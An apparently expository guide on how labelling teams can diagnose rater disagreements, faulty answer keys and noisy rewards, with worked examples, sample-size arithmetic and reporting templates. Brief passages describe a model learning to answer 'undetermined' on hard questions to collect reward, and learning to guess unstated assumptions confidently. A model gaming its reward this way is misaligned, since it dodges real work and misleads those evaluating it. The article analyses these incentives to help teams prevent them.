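The rule works because every forecast blends the two possibilities and so falls between 70% and 90%. The actual share is always at one end of that range, and comparing it with the forecasts shows which end. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) makes the same point in terms of possible worlds. To know whether a 70% vote favours an answer, we need to know how people would have voted if the answer had been false.

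The rule therefore depends on the better-informed raters knowing that they are in a minority. Suppose instead that both groups assume 90% of people share their view. The average forecast for fourteen is then 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%. The actual share is higher, at 70%, so the rule picks fourteen, which is wrong. Experts who have forgotten what beginners believe could easily overestimate how many people agree with them.

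It also needs a lot of raters. In the table, the vote for fourteen is only 9 points below the forecast when thirty is right. With ten raters, the standard error on the vote is about 14 points, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. It takes around a hundred raters to make the gap twice the standard error. For questions with several possible answers, *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) constructs a case in which the most surprisingly popular answer is wrong regardless of whose forecast is used. Raters must also report honestly. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out that someone who knows the rule can help their preferred answer by forecasting that few people will choose it.

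The rule returns an answer even when an item has no right one, which is its worst failure for a labelling team. If the tenant never says where she lives, the rule may favour a deadline that applies in more places than raters expected. On a contested item, it favours the side whose support people underestimated. A safer use of the rule is to consult a tenancy lawyer when the popular and surprisingly popular answers differ. The lawyer can also notice that the city is missing.

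### What a wrong key rewards

A wrong key does different damage in training than in testing. In the group-based method from the first section, training favours answers whose reward of 1 or 0 beats the group's average. If the key wrongly lists 14 days, and the model answers "30 days" seven times and "14 days" once, the average reward is 0.125. The one wrong answer is then 0.875 above average, and each of the seven right answers is 0.125 below. Some versions divide these differences by the rewards' standard deviation, which gives 2.65 and −0.38. The rarer the wrong answer is in the group, the more strongly training reinforces each instance of it.

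If the model never answers fourteen, every attempt earns 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. A typing error in a long numerical answer will therefore mostly waste computing power. A misconception marked as the correct answer is more dangerous, because the model has probably been trained on many copies of it and will sometimes repeat it.

Software that checks answers can reject right ones and accept wrong ones. If a checker accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, the expected difference in reward between them is t − f. A checker that rejects 30% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones still leaves a difference of 0.65. The factor of 1 − 2ε that Wilson and colleagues derived for random flips is the special case where t is 1 − ε and f is ε.

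The formula assumes random errors, but formal checkers can also make systematic errors, which are more harmful. In one example from *LeanPRM*, a step correctly uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ. The Lean translation names the relevant theorem in a form that the installed library doesn't accept, so the step is labelled as a misapplied theorem. If the translator makes the same mistake every time that theorem comes up, a model trained on the labels could learn to avoid a valid method.

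Experiments on noisy rewards can also be too reassuring. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on deliberately wrong answers, and its score on a standard mathematics test rose by about 24 percentage points, compared with about 29 when it was trained on correct answers. The training had apparently brought out skills the model already had. Similar rewards often did not improve Llama and OLMo models. A rising score therefore doesn't show that the answer key was sound, and one model's tolerance of noise may not carry over to another.

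Training on an ambiguous key gives a model bad habits even when the key's answer is defensible. On the metal fatigue question, a model earns the reward by assuming 10 million cycles without saying so. A model that gives results for both conventions, or asks which one to use, may earn nothing. Over many such questions, training would favour guessing the question writer's assumptions and stating the result confidently.

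### Judgments without a key

Some judgments have no answer key because nobody can yet check them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied one of these, the quality of AI safety research proposals, and used human agreement as the standard because they had no independent way to tell which proposals were better.

An AI model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated them, with four researchers assigned to each question. They worked alone to score each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Reading averaged about six minutes per proposal, and discussion about four.

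The design includes a version of the two-panel test, because each pair's scores can be compared with those of the other pair, whom they never spoke to. Before discussion, researchers agreed with the other pair on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues report that after discussion, agreement was 68% among judgments that researchers marked as strongly confident, but 49% across all confidence levels. As with the radiologists' panels, discussion didn't reliably bring separate groups closer together.

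The researchers recorded the discussions and used an AI model to sort the causes of disagreement.

| Cause | Share | Closest kind of split |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Slip |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Ambiguous |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | Ambiguous |
| One didn't know about earlier work | 9% | Hard |
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% | Hard, but nobody can check yet |
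| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% | Contested |
| Other | 19% | Unknown |

The largest category falls between the others because an experiment could eventually show which researcher was right about a technique, but labelling more carefully will not.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only judgments with strong confidence and a gap of at least two points between the scores, and they limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, while most others scored close to 50%.

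It would be a mistake to read 77% as the highest score a model could reach. At least three situations would produce it.

| What might lie behind 77% agreement | Highest score for a model that doesn't know who labelled each pair |
|---|---|
| Every pair has a better proposal, and each researcher independently picks it 87% of the time | 87% |
| 54% of pairs are clear, and the other 46% are coin tosses | 77% |
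| Researchers belong to two schools that always disagree, and 87% belong to the larger one | 87% |

The first and third rows use the same sum, 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77, but one describes hard items and the other contested ones. The figure is also uncertain, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points from 85 pairs, and more in practice because the pairs share proposals. Most comparisons combined scores from different researchers, which adds noise. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

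The 77% also applies only to pairs that passed the filters. It is a reasonable standard for those pairs, but choosing research often means judging proposals that confident people disagree about, and the filters remove many of those. To find out how much of the remaining 23% is due to difficulty, Baig and colleagues could have the same researchers score the pairs again months later, or fund some of the proposals and see how the work turns out.

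The gap between 60% and 77% also reflects factors other than judgment. Researchers and models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models still gave weight to how well it did. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Fable 5 did better on pairs from different questions, at 69%.

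Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored at about chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score was about 41%, but a single model's score on 92 pairs has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so this score doesn't necessarily mean the model has the researchers' preferences backwards.

### Choosing a remedy

A team that finds a faulty item has five main options.

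| Remedy | When to use it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the key | Experts who see the reasons for both answers agree that the key is wrong | The new key copies an error that experts or models share |
| Accept several answers | Each answer follows from a standard convention | A long list lets lucky guesses through |
| Rewrite the question | A missing fact or convention would settle it | The new wording gives away part of the solution |
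| Allow "undetermined" | Nothing in the question settles it, and noticing that is part of the task | Models use it to avoid hard questions |
| Exclude the item | Nobody available can settle it | The test drifts towards subjects that are easy to check |

Any of the middle three options could work for the metal fatigue question. Accepting both standard answers is quickest. Adding "assume 10 million cycles" to the question leaves a single correct answer, which suits automatic checking. Leaving the question unchanged and marking it "undetermined" tests whether a model notices the missing convention, which matters more for an engineering assistant than for a physics exam.

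*Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026) rewrites HLE questions by adding background, instructing a language model to leave out anything that reveals the answer. According to its title, this doubled performance. Much of the gain may come from supplying missing context, just as missing information was associated with more splits among HealthBench's physicians. But background that omits the answer can still supply the method, for instance by naming the formula to use. Adding the same kind of background to questions that experts consider complete would show how much of the gain comes from help with solving the questions rather than from clarifying them.

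The answer "undetermined" needs careful scoring. Suppose it is correct for 5% of questions, and a model has a 2% chance of solving a very hard question. If the model can't tell which questions are faulty, it will score better on this one by answering "undetermined", and training will teach it to give that answer whenever it is stuck. Requiring the model to name the missing fact, and offering "I don't know" as a separate option, makes it harder to get credit this way.

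Excluding doubtful questions is usually fine in training, where a developer can replace them, but in a test it changes what the score measures. Dropping HLE's 689 uncertain questions removes a good deal of the physics, engineering and humanities, so a model strong in mathematics may look better. Zhai and colleagues publish those questions separately, each with the source of the doubt and the kind of expert who could resolve it, so that a physicist, for example, can later return some of them to the exam.

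## Sorting a dataset's disagreements, with a worked example

A team can sort its splits by cause, starting with the cheapest tests so that few items reach the expensive ones.

Pathologists have sorted diagnostic disagreements in a similar way. For *A framework for evaluating diagnostic discordance in pathology discovered during research studies* (2014), Feng, Weaver and colleagues had an expert reread 407 breast biopsies. The expert's diagnosis differed from the one in the research database for 131 (32%). Merging the categories that doctors treat in similar ways left 50 disagreements. Of these, 12 were data errors, such as the wrong slides reaching the expert or a clerk miscoding a report. In 20 of the remaining 38, at least one pathologist had noted that the case was borderline.

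A labelling team can make the same two checks before it pays for another rating. It can check whether its training method treats the two labels alike, in which case it can ignore the split, and it can check the logs to confirm that both raters saw the same version of the item.

### A thousand items, two hundred splits

The figures in this example are invented. Two raters each labelled the same 1,000 items, which took 2,000 ratings, where a rating is one person judging one item once. After the checks above, 200 splits remain.

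| Step | Items going in | New ratings | Items settled | Items left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Second look | 200 | 400 | 60 slips | 140 |
| 2. More raters | 140 | 520 | 30 hard | 110 |
| 3. Missing facts and clearer rules | 110 | 250 | 40 ambiguous | 70 |
| 4. Two separate panels | 70 | 1,260 | 25 hard, 5 ambiguous | 40 |
| 5. Test for stable camps | 40 | 500 | 20 contested | 20 |
| Total | | 2,930 | 180 | 20 unexplained |

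**Step 1.** Both raters judge each item they disagreed on again, without seeing any earlier answers, and they now agree on 90 items. When a rater has switched, the team shows her the original choice and asks why she changed it. On 60 items she can name a mistake, such as reading the answers in the wrong order, and the team records a slip. The other 30 stay in the queue. Two raters with no settled preference will agree about half the time on a second look, so agreement alone doesn't show that anyone slipped.

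**Step 2.** Three new raters judge each remaining item, give a short reason and say whether they would also accept the other answer. Their knowledge matters more than their votes. If one rater in five knows the tenancy statute, there is a 49% chance that at least one of the three will cite it. On 50 items, at least one rater cites evidence that others can check. The two original raters see that evidence, but not the vote count, and judge those items again, which takes another 100 ratings. They now agree on 30 of the items, and the team records those as hard.

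**Step 3.** The written reasons suggest that 30 of the remaining items are missing a fact and 20 fall under an unclear rule. Adding the facts and rewriting the rules costs about as much as 100 ratings. Three new raters then judge each of the 50 revised items, and all three agree on 40. About three of those 40 agreements are probably luck, since three raters guessing between two labels would all agree a quarter of the time.

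**Step 4.** Two panels of three raters give up to 18 ratings per item in total, with up to two rounds of discussion. The team records an item as hard only if both panels choose the same label and cite the same evidence, which happens on 25 items. On 5 others, both panels name the same missing fact.

**Step 5.** Of the last 40 items, 25 raise the same question, whether the assistant should take its user's side against someone who is absent. The team recruits ten raters, five who said beforehand that it should and five who want fairness for outsiders. The raters confirm that they agree on the facts and the instructions, judge all 25 items, and judge them again a month later. An item counts as contested if the majority of each group takes its expected side both times. If everyone were guessing, that would happen on one item in sixteen. Twenty of the 25 items meet this test. The team records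 the other five as unexplained, along with the 15 that have no question in common.

The last step is to store a cause and a treatment for each item.

| Cause | Items | What the team stores |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | 60 | The corrected label |
| Hard | 55 | The label and the evidence that settled it |
| Ambiguous | 45 | The revised item or rule, and the original item with an answer that asks for any missing fact |
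| Contested | 20 | Every vote, and the published rule if there is one |
| Unexplained | 20 | Every vote, and no reference label |

The panels account for 43% of the ratings used in sorting, so the total depends heavily on how many items reach them. Suppose the raters' reasons are vague and step 3 settles only 10 items instead of 40. The other 30 go to the panels, which adds 540 ratings and brings the total to 3,470. If the panels find the missing fact in half of them and the rest have nothing in common, the team ends up with 30 ambiguous items instead of 45, and 35 unexplained ones instead of 20. The items are the same in both cases, so the number labeled "ambiguous" partly reflects how good the team is at finding what is missing.

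A team with 20,000 splits can sort a random 200 instead of all of them. This takes the same 2,930 ratings and gives an estimated ambiguous share of 22.5%, plus or minus about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to decide whether the instructions need work, although the other 19,800 splits still have no recorded cause.

### How many ratings an answer takes

A few more votes on every split item would reveal little about how divided opinion is, though buying and counting them would be simpler. If opinion on an item is evenly divided, five raters will split 3–2 either way 62.5% of the time. If 80% of people agree, five raters will still split 3–2 about 26% of the time.

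Those figures assume five new raters. A team that adds three votes to a 1–1 split learns even less, because it chose the item for being split. The five votes then come out 3–2 in 75% of cases where people are evenly divided and 48% of cases where 80% agree.

To tell a true share p from an even split, with a two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of success, a team needs about

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

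| True share | Ratings needed on one item |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |

Collecting 47 ratings for each of the 140 items left after the second look would take 6,580 ratings. That is more than twice as many as the whole sort required, and they would show how raters split on each item but not why.

Pooling similar items reduces the number of ratings needed. Suppose the team wants to know whether people generally lean 70–30 towards the user on the 25 items about absent third parties. If every rating comes from a different person, 47 ratings across the whole group are enough, while collecting 47 for each item would take 1,175. Ratings from the same person add less information. If each rater judges m items, and one person's votes on different items have correlation r, the team needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many ratings. With five items each and a correlation of 0.5, that means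 141 ratings from 29 people. The result describes the group of items, and any one of them could be an exception.

The correction for repeated raters can be large. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons between two AI models by resampling real human ratings. In one dataset, social media comments were grouped in batches of 20, and the same people judged every comment in a batch. Detecting a difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when the simulation ignored the batches and 2,500 when it kept them together.

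It takes even fewer repeat ratings to tell whether an even split comes from two camps or from guessing. If ten people judge the item twice and all of them are guessing, the chance that nobody changes their answer is about one in a thousand. Raters who aren't guessing can also change an answer by mistake, so the team should allow for a change or two and look at several items together.

Studies disagree on whether to buy more items or more ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item could make a comparison of two models more reproducible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The choice of measure may explain part of the conflict.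 On the batched comments, Pandita and colleagues got the best results with one rating per item when they measured accuracy, but with 20 when they measured how closely a model matches the spread of votes. Sorting disagreements depends on that spread, so it needs many ratings on few items.

For graded scores, researchers can use a small first batch to choose the number of raters. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings by language models, uses 3(1 − ρ)/ρ raters, rounded up, where ρ is the correlation between two people's scores for the same drawing. That many raters give an average score with a reliability of at least 0.75. If ρ is 0.39, five are enough. The average can be reliable even when raters are split into two groups that disagree, because new raters with the same mix of views would produce nearly the same average.

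### Checking the causes

People who assign causes disagree with each other too. *Clinical impact and frequency of anatomic pathology errors in cancer diagnoses* (Raab, Grzybicki and colleagues, 2005) examined errors at four hospitals. Reviewers attributed each error to either a pathologist's misreading or a poor tissue sample. The share attributed to misreading ranged from 5% to 51% across hospitals, and kappa between pairs of reviewers ranged from 0.12 to 0.74. The hospitals may really have differed, but with agreement that low, some of the gap probably came from the reviewers.

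A second team should use the raw votes and reasons to assign causes to a sample of the disagreements, without seeing the first team's conclusions. But the *ToxiREX* annotators sorted their own disagreements after seeing each other's answers. People in that position may find it easier to call two answers equally valid than to admit a mistake. The work was also so slow that they covered only 47 of 499 English comments.

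Transcripts of panel discussions are good material for a second team to analyse. Allison, Reisch and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding diagnostic variability in breast pathology*, studied 16 hours of meetings about 201 biopsies. They traced disagreements to the pathologists' opinions, the way the study coded diagnoses, and poor specimens. The coding problems led them to develop a standard electronic form.

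Agreement on causes needs the same care as agreement on labels. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), two people examined 27 cases in which an AI agent had failed to reproduce a published result. They agreed on the type of discrepancy in 96% of cases but on its source in only 48%, largely because one of them chose "unsure" more often. Kappa for the type was 0 despite 96% agreement, an extreme case of the prevalence effect.

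Asking questions in a fixed order may help sorters agree. In *Use of a new method in reaching consensus on the cause* (Raab, Stone and colleagues, 2006), five pathologists first judged whether a lung specimen was good enough for anyone to interpret, then what had caused the error. Kappa between pairs of pathologists ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. The 2005 figures come from different cases, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A labelling team could likewise ask its sorters whether an item contains enough information to settle the label before they judge who was right.

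A single rater's note that an item is borderline is weak evidence. In the biopsy study, the expert called 15 of the 38 disputed cases borderline and the original pathologists called 6 borderline, but Feng and colleagues found only one case on both lists. Lists of those lengths drawn at random from the 38 cases would share about two on average.

The team can test the whole procedure with **planted items**. They can delete a needed fact from a clear item, reverse one label on another, add specialist questions with verified answers, and reuse contested items from an earlier project. Ten items of each kind will reveal only large failures, because if the procedure sorts eight of ten correctly, its true success rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

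Unanimous items need checking too, since the procedure has examined only splits. In diagnostic testing, retesting only the samples on which two tests disagree is called discrepant resolution, and the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* devotes an appendix to its problems. Suppose a specialist checks 100 of the 800 unanimous items and finds four wrong labels. The best estimate is then 32 shared mistakes among the 800, with a 95% interval of 9 to 79. The unanimous items could therefore contain more hard items than the 55 found among the splits.

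*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a cybersecurity test for AI agents, gives a real example of this arithmetic. Reviewers checked 90 of 1,400 tasks with undisputed labels, without seeing those labels, and found two errors, or 2.2% of the sample. But both errors came from a group the auditors had deliberately oversampled, and weighting for this lowers the estimate to 0.85%, or about 12 tasks. The 40 sampled tasks with no recorded inconsistency contained no errors, but the error rate among all such tasks could still be as high as 7.5%.

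AI models' answers can also help identify labels to recheck. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models' answers to 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions, every usable answer was the same and contradicted the answer key. But when two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, so their agreement doesn't prove that the key is wrong.

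Specialists' verdicts need checking as well. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical chatbots' answers, reports low agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) among both the medical experts and the fact-checkers who reviewed the first labels. If a specialist overturns a unanimous label, a second specialist should judge the item without knowing about the reversal.

The team can check the causes its sorters assign by **testing the remedy**. If an item is ambiguous because it lacks a fact, raters should agree once they have that fact. The team can take 40 new items that its sorters call ambiguous, add the missing fact to a random half, and have two new raters judge all 40. Agreement on 18 of the 20 revised items and 11 of the 20 unchanged ones would support the sorters' diagnosis.

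In the invented project, these checks add about 880 ratings, or 30% of the cost of the sort.

| Check | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Second team reads 50 records, at the cost of two ratings each | 100 |
| 40 planted items go through the procedure, at about 15 ratings each | 600 |
| Specialist checks 100 unanimous items | 100 |
| Two fresh raters judge 40 items to test the remedy | 80 |

Including the first labels, the project takes 5,810 ratings. It would cost more than that number suggests, since specialists charge more than ordinary raters.

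### Signs that the sorting has failed

- "Ambiguous" becomes the home of everything expensive. Sorters use it for items that would otherwise need a specialist or a panel. They should have to name the missing fact or the unsettled rule each time.
- One category mixes several causes. *An Analysis of Diagnostic Discrepancies in the Pathology Departments* assigned 16 of 28 errors to "discrepancy in microscopy". Most were either very difficult diagnoses or cases on which pathologists often differ, which are close to hard and ambiguous items.
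- Nothing is left unexplained. The panel that Allison and colleagues studied reached a consensus on every case, even though many disagreements were about whether a case met the criteria. A team with a result like that should check whether a second panel would reach the same answers.
- One rater, one sorter or one week accounts for most of a category. In the Setswana tweets, Abdulmumin and colleagues found that length and language mix made almost no difference to kappa, which points to the raters' circumstances more than to the text.
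- Most "contested" items are ones on which the team's preferred answer lost the vote.
- Kappa rises after the sort, but specialists find as many errors among unanimous items as before.

### What to publish

Templates for documenting datasets exist, including datasheets, data statements and CrowdWorkSheets, but many teams don't document their checks. Harvey and colleagues report that eight of their ten interviewees looked over a sample of labels by eye, usually without writing up the result. When asked about repeat ratings, one interviewee replied, "Like, check over your own work?" Harvey and colleagues also cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology that found only 56 reporting repeat ratings.

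| Level | Fields |
|---|---|
| Each rating | Rater's code, time, version of the item and instructions, order of the answers, label, other labels the rater would accept, reason |
| Each split | Original votes, cause, possible second cause, evidence for the cause, step that settled it, treatment, reference label and its source |
| Whole dataset | Items and ratings at each step, items excluded, agreement on causes, results for planted items, error rate among unanimous items, who the raters were and what they earned |

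Each rater's code should stay the same across items. Without a consistent code, nobody can look for camps among raters or correct for repeated raters, and Pandita and colleagues note that standard evaluations often lack one. Timestamps let researchers discover that agreement on the Setswana tweets fell as the time between raters' labels grew.

The field for a second cause is useful because causes interact. For example, Xu and Jurgens point out that ambiguous wording can lead different groups to read the same text in systematically different ways. *ToxiREX* also has a "conditional" category for disagreements that follow from an earlier one. If two raters disagree about whom a comment attacks, they will probably also disagree about what it accuses that person of, and counting both disagreements would exaggerate how much the raters differ.

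*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of documents sorted by type, is a good model for reporting doubtful items. The project lead reviewed every label that annotators had marked wrong or unsure, and a sample of those they had marked right. The audit separates documents that fit no category, documents that belong in a different one and documents that fit several. It counts unresolved cases as neither correct nor incorrect. The team also released its corrections.

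Other projects drop the items they can't settle. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding errors in reasoning about audio, discards an item if three human annotators all give different answers. It would be better to publish such items separately, as the auditors of Humanity's Last Exam did.

Detailed records can also expose raters, because a permanent code, exact working times and stated views may together identify someone. A team can publish times to the nearest hour and replace each rater's stated views with the name of her group, while keeping the full record for auditors who agree not to share it.
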